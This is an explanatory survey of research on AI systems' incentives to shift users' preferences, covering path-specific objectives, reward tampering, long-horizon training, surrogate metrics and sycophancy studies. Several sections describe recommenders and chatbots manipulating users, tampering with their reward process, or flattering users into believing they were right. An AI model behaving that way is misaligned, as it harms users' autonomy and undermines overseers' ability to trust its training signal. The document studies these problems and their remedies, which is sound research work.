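Everitt and colleagues suggested breaking the last link in the chain by rewarding the feed for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of for real clicks. The model has to predict what the original user would open, without the effect of earlier posts, and they suggest training it on how many clicks each post gets when offered on its own. The arrow from stories to taste remains, so the feed can still change Ines's taste, but doing so does not increase its reward.

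A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), an Alignment Forum critique of this design, illustrates its effect with an example. A site suggests five posts in turn, and visitors leave the first time they decline a suggestion. They follow a link about cats half the time. They follow a first link about pandas only 40 per cent of the time, but anyone who does becomes so fond of pandas that they follow every later panda link. Five panda posts therefore bring 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts about 0.97. If the system predicts clicks as if visitors' opinions never changed, it predicts only 0.66 clicks for pandas and shows cats. The commenter counts this as a benefit, and describes it as a type of myopia that makes the system under-invest in changing opinions. But the site loses about half its clicks, and some visitors would have been glad to discover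 pandas.

### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues generalized this design to any part of the world they call *delicate*, meaning hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might be an example, since designers may think it wrong to rank them or may not trust themselves to describe the good ones. Other delicate variables, such as a market price or the reward program itself, have little to do with people's minds. The law may forbid a trading system to push a price in a given direction, even if its owner could state that direction clearly. A penalty for altering the reward program is hard to enforce, because a system that has altered the program may no longer receive the penalty.

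Leaving preferences out of the reward formula doesn't help. A reward that counts only clicks still depends on Ines's taste, because her taste affects what she clicks.

The rest of the world is *robust state*, and the system can plan over it as far ahead as its horizon allows. This makes the approach more selective than myopic training. If Ines can follow the second part of an investigation only after reading the first, a path-specific feed can show her a slow first part because it leads to clicks on the second. Myopic training doesn't reward this, since it counts only immediate clicks. The example assumes that designers count what she has read as robust and what she likes as delicate, and the two are not always easy to separate.

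### Scoring an action with preferences it did not cause

To score an action, designers first choose a *default action*, $\bar a$, and a policy $\pi$ that the system will follow at later steps. They predict how the user's preferences would develop if the system took the default action. Then they simulate the action they want to score, $a$, and let it have all its usual effects, except that wherever the simulation calls for the user's preferences they insert the ones predicted under the default. The total reward in this simulation is the action's score. They do the same for every other available action, and training favours the one with the highest score. In the paper's notation the score is

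$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a},$$

where $\mathbf{Z}$ is the delicate state at all later steps and $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ is the course it would take under the default action. Strictly, the path-specific effect is this score minus what the default action would have earned, but the subtraction is the same for every $a$ and doesn't alter the choice.

In the diagram, inserting preferences removes every arrow to them from the present action, later actions and the robust state. No chain then leads from the action to the preferences, so by Everitt and colleagues' test the system has no incentive to control them.

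In the version where Ines opens 28 per cent of sensational stories and 30 per cent of dry reports, a long-horizon feed gains by changing her. If the default action is to show dry reports and keep showing them, her predicted taste for scandal stays at 28 per cent. A hundred sensational stories then score 28 instead of 38, against 30 for a hundred dry reports, so the feed shows her dry reports. In the version where she opens 32 per cent of sensational stories, they score 32 against 30, so the feed shows them and her taste drifts just as it did under myopic training.

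Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to supply the inserted preferences:

| Method | Preferences inserted | When it is usable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Those that would develop under a trusted policy | Designers can simulate the whole system |
| State baseline | Those given by a rule for how preferences usually develop | Designers know the usual course of change |
| Fixed state | A recorded value, such as the user's initial preferences | Designers expect little change |

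They consider the policy baseline the most principled method and the other two to be heuristics. If designers insert the preferences that the system's own behaviour would produce, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning. Whichever method they choose, the inserted preferences must not depend, even indirectly, on the action under evaluation, or the incentive to shift the user's preferences returns.

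The feed's choices also depend on where the forecast starts. Suppose the trusted policy for Ines picks stories at random. Half of them are sensational, so her forecast taste rises by 0.1 percentage points with each story. The paper's policy baseline restarts the forecast from the user's present state at every decision, so the feed always compares 28 with 30 and keeps to dry reports. If designers ran a single forecast from the first day, it would pass 30 per cent at the twenty-second story. From then on, the feed would show sensational stories to a reader who has seen only dry reports and still prefers them.

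### Barging a person into the river

The researchers first tried the method in a very small world where an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The ice cream melts if the agent takes the long route, and a person is blocking the short one, which runs beside a river. The agent can take either route or knock the person into the water.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
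|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, and the task ends | Reward 1, and the task ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the task ends |
| Barge | The person falls in; reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges, takes the short way and earns 10. For the path-specific agent, the researchers treated the person's position as delicate and set it to "on the path" in every simulation. The short way is then never worth taking, even after barging, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1. The researchers also judged the outcome by a corrected total that subtracts 11 points for barging. The ordinary agent's corrected total is −1, while the path-specific agent's is still 1, even though it was trained without a penalty for barging.

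The path-specific agent also responds to changes it had no incentive to cause. When the researchers made it choose at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes barged by accident. The person was then in the river, so the agent took the short way for a reward of 10. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 on the corrected measure. An agent that never took the short way would have scored lower even on the corrected measure. The researchers consider this flexibility desirable in many cases.

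But the agent also has no incentive to pull the person out. A feed that started each forecast from the user's current tastes would behave similarly. If it accidentally made Ines fond of scandal, it would treat her new taste as a given and show her more scandal. A penalty tied to her initial preferences would at least give the feed an incentive to lead her back to them.

### Earlier proposals as special cases

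Several older safety proposals are path-specific objectives with particular choices of inserted state. The preference model of Everitt and colleagues is a fixed state, since designers train it once and freeze it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues studied agents that might tamper with their own reward process, which makes the reward function the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues classify one remedy from that paper, evaluating future states with the current reward function, as a fixed state too. Another, *counterfactual reward functions*, amounts to a policy baseline. Armstrong and co-authors proposed a similar method, *uninfluenceable* reward learning, in 2020. The agent learns its reward function from what would have happened if it had not acted, so its actions can't steer what it learns.

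Taylor (2016) gives an early version of the general idea in a post, *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, and credits it to Chris Olah. Taylor's rule holds the channel fixed at whatever the agent's own behaviour produces, and this has odd results. In one example, an agent can shut down at once, press its own shutdown button and then shut down, make ten paperclips (which causes the button to be pressed), or destroy the button and make nine paperclips. If the button stays unpressed, the agent earns one point per paperclip. If the button is pressed, the agent earns ten points for shutting down at once, five for pressing the button itself, and none for making paperclips.

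No single action satisfies the rule. If the agent shuts down, the button stays unpressed, and making ten paperclips would have been better with an unpressed button. If it makes ten paperclips, the button ends up pressed, and shutting down would have been better with a pressed button. The only solution is to choose between the two at random, with equal odds for these payoffs. The agent does leave the button intact, as intended. Farquhar and colleagues require an inserted state that doesn't depend on the policy being trained, so their agent never has to find a policy that is best given the state that policy produces.

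A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out another defect. The agent ignores information that matters only through the channel, such as a coin flip that decides whether somebody presses the button. The commenter wanted an agent that reacts to such information without trying to influence the channel. The barging agent comes closer to this, because it checks where the person is before it acts.

*Context swapping*, a method from Krueger and colleagues, does not need simulated preferences. It trains several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves every learner to the next copy at each step. If a learner gives up reward now to make its users easier to predict, another learner gets the benefit, because the first has already moved on. In their prisoner's dilemma tests, this cut the unwanted cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although with ten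 learners and selection after every step, up to 20 per cent of moves were still cooperative. Context swapping didn't work well in their news simulation.

Farquhar and colleagues explain the failure by comparing the method with a policy baseline. The copies of the environment diverge after the start, so a learner's new users are no longer a counterfactual version of its old ones. Each learner also returns to the same copy after a full rotation, so the method weakens the incentive but does not remove it.

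### The recommender experiment

The main test of path-specific objectives used the same news simulation, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, recommenders choose an article type for a sample of users and earn a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal, so they appear more often, and all users become more interested in whatever they see. Every 10 steps, an outer loop replaces the worst recommenders with copies of the best, which favours recommenders that have made their users more predictable.

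The researchers treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, because they thought a news service may fairly win loyalty by being good. They changed only the score that the outer loop uses. The fixed-state score was calculated as if interests had stayed at their initial values. The policy baseline used interests simulated under random recommendations, and the state baseline assumed that each user's interest in their favourite topic grows slightly at every step. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, and they repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

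All three variants slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slightly ahead, while loyalty shifted as much as before. The objective therefore removed the incentive to change interests, as intended, but kept the permitted incentive to change loyalty. Accuracy hardly changed, and training took at most 15 per cent longer. Context swapping seemed to reduce drift at first because it slowed learning, but it later made the recommenders more accurate, and interests then drifted further.

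Some drift remained, as it did even under random recommendations. The researchers offer no corrected total like the one for barging because, as they acknowledge, they don't know how the users' interests should develop.

### What an experiment cannot identify

A platform can't measure these scores by running a trial on its users, except for effects over a single step. The obstacle is any variable that affects the reward both through preferences and in other ways. For example, what Ines reads today affects her clicks tomorrow through her taste, and also directly, because she won't open a story she has already finished. Scoring a story requires knowing what she would click if she had read it but had the taste she would have developed from reading the default story instead. No experiment can show this, because it can't give one reader both histories.

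Designers can calculate the scores in a simulator, where they know how all the variables depend on each other, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that weaker assumptions may sometimes be enough to bound the scores. Even a bad forecast removes the control incentive, as long as it doesn't depend on the system's action. But the system then optimizes for preferences the user doesn't have, so it may perform badly and still cause harmful side effects.

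Designers also need to draw the causal diagram, observe at least part of the user's psychological state and make a moral decision about which parts of that state are delicate. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post adds that one user's clicks are too few to model that user's original opinions accurately, so a platform has to pool data from many people, and in pooled data the original opinions are hard to tell apart from influenced ones. Learning from only one post per user would solve this but would discard most of the training data.

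### The longsword and the mace

Armstrong and Gorman argue that replacing a user's preferences while leaving everything else equal may not be well defined. In their example, a mobile game company can match a new player against a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon, so that the player attributes the loss to the weapon and buys one. To remove the incentive to do this, designers score each match by the purchases they would expect if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

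This works if the two weapons are a plain longsword and a gaudy, more expensive sword that is no better. Either match teaches the player that swords are useful, but only the match against the gaudy sword changes the player's ranking of the two. With the original ranking restored, the system predicts a longsword sale after either match, so it neither gains nor loses by choosing the manipulative one. Armstrong and Gorman remark that such methods often still allow bad policies.

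If the expensive weapon is a mace, a player who loses to it comes to overrate maces and also learns how to use one. The system has to predict what a player would buy who has learned to use a mace but still ranks the weapons as before, and in this example its data include no such player. The data fit two explanations equally well, that players buy maces because they rank them higher or because they know how to use them. If the system learns the second, restoring the old ranking does not change its predictions, and it keeps matching players against opponents who use maces. More data may not solve the problem, because the few players who fit the description may be unusual. If they are artists who buy maces for their looks, for example, the system would choose everyone's matches based on how artists behave.

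The *Agent Incentives* team agreed in the comments that a system without a control incentive may still influence a variable as a side effect, especially when that variable is statistically related to the reward. They maintained that control incentives capture a system's instrumental goals, and said they had added "instrumental" to the name to make the distinction clear. Armstrong replied that the danger was greater than side effects, because the system can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The team accepted that there might be "some interesting subtleties".

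The diagram theorem still holds after this exchange, because it concerns a system scored by the correct counterfactual. A system that learns its predictions from data may not find that counterfactual. One commenter proposed also treating the player's knowledge as delicate, along with any other variable that carries the same information. Each addition blocks another route for manipulation but makes the system less able to choose well, and the commenter concluded that in practice it would be simpler to pick opponents at random. Ines's feed has the same problem. Its designers need to know how often she would open a hundredth celebrity scandal if she had read the first ninety-nine without coming to like them more. Few readers like that exist, because most people who don't enjoy scandals stop reading them.

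### Stability

The approach also depends on the delicate state being stable against accidental changes. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling, or even use as a mallet. Similarly, a program that makes people type "Delete my_repo" before it erases their work guards against accidents but doesn't stop an attacker. Path-specific objectives suit states with that kind of protection, because they remove the system's incentive to manipulate the state but don't prevent it from changing the state by accident.

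A single harmful case disproves stability, but no general method exists for proving it. Farquhar and colleagues describe stability as contingent and a matter of degree. They expect it in systems that designers can isolate, such as the program that computes a reward, and in systems that already withstand competing pressures. They also describe how a user's politics could fail to be stable. If the content that most interests a user, given their present world-view, also happens to radicalize them, a feed optimized only for today's click will radicalize them. Inserting unchanged preferences into the score does not prevent this. Ines's 32 per cent version has the same structure.

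Carroll and colleagues objected in 2024 that many real domains don't seem to be stable, citing the 2022 recommender simulation as evidence. This was one of their reasons for counting predictable side effects as influence incentives. The simulation is weak evidence about real domains because drift was built into it, but it shows that designers can't infer stability from the absence of an incentive. For a commercial feed, they would have to measure stability, for example by checking whether users who get a path-specific version still drift in ways they later regret.

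### Applications to language models

Researchers have applied parts of this framework to language models, but mostly for purposes other than protecting a user's preferences. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) was an intermediate step that used path-specific objectives in two small games. In one, a war game, one player could gain by misleading another. The researchers removed the link between the two players' decisions during training, so the first player learned only from the reward it got directly, and honesty became its best policy.

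*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) uses causal influence diagrams in the prompt. A language-model agent draws a diagram of its task, uses it to choose actions and revises it as it learns more. This may help the agent notice a harmful effect, but the method doesn't change what training rewards.

Two papers from 2026 use related causal ideas. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* trains a reward model, which predicts human ratings, to separate the features of an answer that should affect its rating from those that should not. This reward model predicted ratings better than the other reward models tested, in both mathematics and open-ended dialogue. In the mathematical tests, models trained with those other reward models lost accuracy as training went on.

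*Resist and Update* (2026) comes closest to inserting a counterfactual state. It runs a model on a question in which the user presses for a certain answer, and again on the same question without the pressure. It then pushes a few internal variables in the first run towards their values in the second. Across three model families, this made answers resistant to pressure but still responsive to real evidence, and the effect carried over to a sycophancy test. A version that needs only one run lost part of the benefit. However, the substituted state is the model's, and the calculation does not include the user's beliefs or wants.

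The closest case in which researchers changed a language model's training objective is *MONA*, where Farquhar and colleagues describe the frozen preference model as a special case of their method. *MONA* removes the incentive to control anything in later steps, not just the user's preferences.

None of these projects trained a chatbot on how its users would have responded if their preferences had developed without it. This would be harder for a chatbot than for a news feed. When a chatbot explains an investment to someone, the same sentences can teach them how it works and make them want it, as the match against the mace did for the player. A designer who treats only the wanting as delicate has to predict what someone would choose if they had learned from the explanation without coming to want the investment because of it. If the designer treats the learning as delicate too, the chatbot is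 not rewarded for what the user learned.

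## The case for training on long-term user outcomes

A chatbot that explains an investment well changes what a person knows, and may rightly change what they want. The methods described so far either penalize the change in preferences or withhold reward for it. Supporters of long-term training would instead base the system's reward on how the person is doing some months later. They argue that a system cannot learn to avoid harm that appears after its reward has stopped, and that the purpose of a service is often to change people for the better.

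### Costs that arrive late

Training compares actions only by the reward it counts. Suppose an action earns an extra reward $g$ now and causes a loss $c$ after $k$ more steps. Training favours avoiding the action only if the horizon includes the loss and

$$\gamma^k c > g,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose today's scandal stories gain the feed some clicks but lead Ines to cancel her account in ninety days. With a horizon of a week, the cancellation has no effect on training, however much it costs the company. With a horizon of a year and a daily discount factor of 0.99, it counts for 40 per cent of its full size, so it changes the feed's behaviour only if it is about two and a half times as large as the gain. The short horizon that keeps a myopic system from profiting by changing its users also means that it loses nothing if they later come to harm.

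Carroll and colleagues built a small DR-MDP around this problem in 2024. A recommender shows either news or clickbait to a user who is either trusting or disillusioned. Clickbait earns more from a trusting user but leaves them disillusioned. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, but they lead to the same choices that the paper's appendix lists for one-step and longer horizons.

| User's state | Reward for news | Reward for clickbait |
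|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 3 | 4 |
| Disillusioned | 1 | 0 |

Suppose also that one piece of news restores a disillusioned user's trust. A recommender with a horizon of one step shows a trusting user clickbait, because 4 is more than 3. It then shows the disillusioned user news, because 1 is more than 0, and goes back to clickbait once trust returns. Over ten steps it earns 25. (Carroll and colleagues' caption describes the myopic recommender as always choosing clickbait, but in their appendix it switches to news for disillusioned users.)

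Training on two steps of reward is enough to change the recommender's first choice from clickbait to news. Clickbait followed by news gives a total reward of 5, while news followed by clickbait gives 7. If training counts ten steps, the best policy shows news nine times and then clickbait once, for a total of 31. It ends with clickbait because the lost trust would lower reward only at an eleventh step, which training doesn't count. If there is no final step and the recommender always plans at least two steps ahead, it shows only news.

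The example also counts against some alternatives to a longer horizon. According to the appendix, the recommender shows clickbait at every step if designers judge its choices by the user's initial preferences, or by the preferences the user would have had if shown only news. A trusting user values each piece of clickbait at 4, so ten pieces score 40. The real user values the first piece at 4 and the other nine at 0, so the true total is 4, compared with 25 for the myopic recommender. Carroll and colleagues class both path-specific objectives and their own 2022 shift penalty as similar to the objective based on preferences after seeing only news.

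The 2022 penalty does somewhat better because it also counts current preferences. But disillusioned users like what they pick less than they would have with trusted preferences, so the distance is negative and the penalty raises the policy's score instead of lowering it. With the three valuations weighted equally, as in the 2022 experiments, the best policy on the invented payoffs shows clickbait five times in ten. A heavy enough penalty on the loss of trust itself would avoid this. The best policy also shows news under the strictest objective in the appendix, which allows only policies that leave the user's natural course unchanged. So the example is a good argument against myopia and substituted preferences, but a weaker one against limiting influence.

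How long the horizon must be depends on when the losses occur. In another artificial case from the appendix, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influencing the user loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, earns 9 on the third, and earns one point less on each step after that, eventually becoming negative. Influence is the best policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps and stops being worthwhile at 16. A designer who lengthened the horizon from five steps to ten to expose delayed losses would therefore create an incentive to influence the user.

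Some evidence from real platforms supports the argument. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube successfully tested the idea that a longer horizon reduces clickbait, and in the Facebook experiment, downranking borderline videos raised engagement. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) formally models a service whose most immediately rewarding content may not keep users engaged. Given some assumptions about how users engage, the service can efficiently compute the best policy by working backwards from later steps if each item's reward is linearly related to its effect on satisfaction. But the model concerns how a service should weigh engagement against revenue, so a company with such a policy has a reason to avoid harm only if it drives users away.

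### When influence is the purpose of the service

People use a tutor or a therapist to change, and Carroll and colleagues point out that the main value of educational assistants and therapy chatbots may likewise lie in influencing the user. They imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user, Charlie, who at that point endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot encourages those patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them without it.

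A natural baseline would allow for the changes Charlie was going to make anyway, but he presumably wants a therapist to help him do better than that. Designers could instead use a more ambitious baseline, such as a patient's usual progress with a good human therapist. They would then have to describe good progress in advance, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. They would also penalize the chatbot for any progress its patients made beyond what they would usually make with the human therapist.

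Another of Carroll and colleagues' examples shows what a user can lose when an AI is cautious. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge energizes her, and she then values further nudges at 100 each. Over two steps, nudging her totals 0 and leaving her alone totals 20. Over three, the totals are 100 and 30, so a trainer rewarded at each step according to her preferences at the time will nudge her if the horizon is at least three steps. A myopic trainer leaves her alone, as does one that judges by her initial or natural preferences or one that is not allowed to influence her.

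But Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for a harmful case. Bob hates the thought of becoming a conspiracy theorist, but would value conspiracy content highly if he became one. The long-horizon objective that gets Diana off the sofa also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The researchers conclude that no objective based only on the mathematical structure can nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. They are also unsure whether nudging Diana is right, since she may have good reason not to want to be bothered.

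The argument from beneficial influence therefore shows that a shift penalty can discourage good changes as well as bad ones. But long-term reward distinguishes the two only when the bad changes eventually lower it. That happens in the clickbait example, because disillusioned users enjoy everything less. Bob's later ratings, however, would be excellent, so long-term reward would not penalize the change in him.

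### Approval now and outcomes later

Recommender research proposed myopia as a safeguard, but *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a Google paper by Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), uses the word for a defect. Developers train chatbots largely on ratings of single replies, assuming that what users prefer in the moment reliably indicates what will benefit them. The paper reviews research on thinking, relationships, emotions and identity. In each area, it describes immediate benefits that ratings capture and slower risks that they miss. For example, a student who uses AI to get past a gap in their skills may feel competent without acquiring the skill. The review also finds lasting benefits, such as less chronic loneliness among AI companion users who already have a moderate social network. A penalty on any change in social habits would discourage that improvement too.

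The most detailed evidence concerns sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the writer in every post used, but the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases on average.

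The researchers then ran two randomized experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves as the person at fault in such a dispute and read an AI reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic, over eight rounds of live chat. Participants answered on seven-point scales. The table gives the average under the sycophantic model minus the average under the non-sycophantic one.

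| Measure | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on those ratings would favour the model that made people less willing to apologize. Cheng and colleagues also found that the sycophantic model mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may help explain why people became less willing to apologize.

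However, participants answered all these questions right after reading or chatting, and nobody checked whether they later apologized. The experiments show that approval and the intention to make amends diverge, but not that the harm takes time to appear. A developer could reward the intention to apologize without lengthening the horizon. In the second experiment, the researchers also couldn't know who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. A delayed survey could easily repeat the mistake of relying on approval, because someone the chatbot has convinced they were right may well report a month later that the conversation helped.

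Other studies have followed people for longer. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists using AI, in which early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite work by Luettgau and colleagues, who found that people readily follow personal advice from AI but that their well-being doesn't improve. A lack of benefit is not the same as harm, but it still means that people's willingness to take a chatbot's advice is a poor measure of the advice's quality. Anderson and colleagues also cite OpenAI's withdrawal of updates that had made its models too flattering as a sign that the problem is not rare.

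None of these studies trained a model on delayed outcomes, so they cannot show that doing so would have prevented the harm. The harm to the cancer specialists may have come simply from the AI doing work they would otherwise have practised on. A model trained to preserve their expertise might have to do less of that work, and we can't tell from the study whether they would still use it. Denton and colleagues also acknowledge that AI is only one of many influences on people's lives, so researchers have trouble tracing a change over a year to a particular thing a model did.

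### Two proposals for language models

Denton and colleagues want developers to train on signals that cover whole conversations and, eventually, months or years of use. Psychologists already collect such evidence through diaries and panel studies, but developers usually get it after they have finished the model, and it rarely affects training. The paper calls for methods of turning this evidence into training objectives and evaluations. Developers would work out where short-term and long-term aims conflict and how to balance them, rather than replace immediate preferences with one fixed idea of welfare.

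Anderson and colleagues make a narrower proposal. They would leave ordinary chatbots unchanged for tasks such as coding and summarizing, but ask each provider to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode optimized for long-term well-being. Their example is someone who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable reply on any one evening, so a rater who sees only that reply has no reason to mark it down. But repeating it for weeks can keep the person from facing the situation honestly.

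In the proposed mode, users would choose whether the model acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. The model would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could always overrule it, which is the paper's main answer to the charge of paternalism. Days or weeks later, users who had agreed to be contacted would answer questions, for example about regret or progress towards their goals. Providers would at first use the answers to evaluate the model, then to train it once researchers had validated them.

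Some critics think that long-term measurement is too noisy and too invasive. Anderson and colleagues concede that it is difficult and must protect privacy, but point out that companies already optimize for engagement and retention, which also have long-term effects on people's lives that nobody audits. Other critics would keep the training as it is and add safeguards to the product, such as a choice of modes. Anderson and colleagues answer that a model trained for approval would keep working against those safeguards.

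Neither paper does much to address the incentive to manipulate. Denton and colleagues come closest when they discuss recommender systems. Platforms that moved from clicks to "long-term value" mostly measured it by retention, and optimizing retention often fails to reduce harms such as addiction and sometimes makes them worse. This is a good reason to measure well-being instead, but they don't consider whether a system might raise its well-being scores by changing the users themselves. Anderson and colleagues list manipulation among the failures that training should explicitly bound, but they don't explain how.

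Supporters of both proposals could fairly reply that short-term feedback isn't safe either. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training a model to earn a thumbs-up already creates an incentive to manipulate users who are vulnerable to it. Users can also leave the opt-in mode, a protection that ordinary training lacks. But that helps only users who notice that something is wrong, and Ines might not have noticed, because she liked her feed by her twentieth session.

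## How delayed outcomes are turned into a training signal

To train on long-term outcomes, a developer needs a number for each user early enough to use it to improve the system. Most companies record whether users come back, or early behaviour that tends to predict whether they will. Researchers have also proposed surveying users later, and showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate. Each of these signals can fail to match welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person.

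| Signal | What it records | When it arrives | Who supplies it | Main gap from welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Whether and how soon the user comes back | Hours to months later | The platform's logs | People also return out of habit |
| Surrogate | Early behaviour that has predicted later outcomes | The same day to a few weeks later | The platform's logs and a statistical model | The prediction can fail, and the outcome it predicts is often just return |
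| Later survey | Satisfaction, regret or well-being | Days to months later | The user | Some users have changed and others have left |
| Simulated hindsight | A rating of a predicted outcome | At once | A human or AI rater | The simulation can be wrong or leave things out |

### Google's ad experiments and what followed

Companies usually compare two versions of a product in an A/B test, which assigns users to the versions at random. Google's search advertising team wanted to know whether bad ads gradually teach people to ignore ads, an effect known as ads blindness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why running a test for longer did not answer this. Showing more ads changes the number of clicks immediately, and the size of that change varies with the season and with other updates to the site. This variation can be larger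 than the slow change in users' habits.

The team solved this by adding a *post-period*, in which both groups saw the same ads after months of different treatment. Any remaining difference in how often they clicked came from what they had learned earlier. To follow the change as it happened, the team also showed the new ads each day to a fresh random group of people who normally saw the old ones. On any given day, this group and the long-term group saw the same ads and differed only in their past exposure.

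Each study took about three months and produced a single data point, so the team built a model to predict the long-term effect from measures available early on. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked drove this effect. Google gave ad quality more weight in its auction and cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half. Users probably welcomed fewer ads, but the team had measured their willingness to click on ads, which matters to Google but may not matter to users.

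Most companies still run short tests and extrapolate. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. At least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or more. The participants thought that an effect rarely changes sign between the short run and the long run, but they named content quality as an exception. Facebook switched off some of its quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months. Short tests are therefore most likely to mislead for content like the sensational news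 Ines reads.

Public evidence that reversals are rare is also thin. As Sigerson and colleagues point out, platforms tend to stop tests that are going badly, so they have less long-run data on harmful changes than on good ones.

### Predicting the outcome early

A *surrogate* is an early measurement that stands in for a later one, as tumour size stands in for survival in cancer trials. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several. They use two sets of data. An experiment records who received a treatment $W$ and some early outcomes $S$. Older records, which need not include the treatment, contain the same early outcomes and the eventual outcome $Y$. From the older records the researchers estimate the *surrogate index*,

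$$\mu(s,x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S=s,\,X=x],$$

where $X$ is background information such as age. They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and compare the average in the treated and untreated groups.

Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. Suppose also that, in the older records, the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point in maths and 0.25 higher for each extra point in reading. The predicted effect on graduation is then $4\times0.5+2\times0.25=2.5$ percentage points. Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme whose participants had been followed for nine years. Their estimate from the first six quarters of data came close to the programme's measured long-term effect on employment, with standard errors 35 per cent smaller.

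Besides random assignment, or something equivalent to it, the method needs two assumptions. *Surrogacy* means that the treatment tells us nothing more about the eventual outcome once we know the early ones:

$$W\perp Y\mid S,X.$$

*Comparability* means that early and late outcomes are related in the same way in both data sets. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes surrogacy as the assumption that this relationship is the same for treated and untreated people, and comparability as the assumption that it is the same in old and new data. Researchers cannot test surrogacy with these two data sets alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome.

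Training a system on a surrogate makes these assumptions less likely to hold. Suppose readers who opened many stories in their first week have usually stayed for a year because they were interested in the news. A feed rewarded for first-week opens can increase them by showing scandal, without making anyone more interested in the news. The index then predicts that Ines will stay, but she cancels after three months. One participant in the workshop gave a similar example of a company that finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60 and starts sending notifications every seven days. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the extreme case, the *surrogate paradox*, in which short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls.

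Surrogates have worked well for deciding which version of a product to launch, which is easier than training a system on them. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 14 days of data from over 200 A/B tests at Netflix to predict effects on day 63. The predictions and the measured effects led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 per cent of the time. Among the tests whose day-63 results would have led to a launch, the surrogate identified 79 per cent in one comparison and 65 per cent in another. But the versions in these tests were designed for reasons other than raising the surrogate. Training a system on the surrogate favours whatever raises it, including actions for which the prediction is wrong, so failures are more likely. Some companies already use surrogates to choose actions. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020),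 for example, uses a surrogate index to decide who should get a price discount in order to raise long-term retention and revenue.

### Rewarding users' return

A platform can also skip the prediction and train on return itself. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, did this at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. Other models predict how likely a user is to watch, like or share each video, and the trained system sets eight weights that combine those predictions into a ranking. When the user next opens the app, the system receives the length of the gap, $T_i$, as the delayed signal for session $i$. Training tries to minimize

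$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,i-1}T_i .$$

Kuaishou used a discount factor of 0.95, which puts nearly two thirds of the weight on the first twenty sessions. Someone who opens the app five times a day reaches twenty sessions in four days, so a harm that appears after three months would carry little weight even in a system built for retention.

User return is hard to learn from. It depends on events outside the app, heavy users come back quickly whatever they see, and the reward arrives hours or days later, when the system may already have changed. Cai and colleagues therefore divided each gap between visits by a predicted gap, trained separate policies for heavy and light users, and gave less weight to data that no longer matched the current policy. They also kept watch time and interactions as additional rewards.

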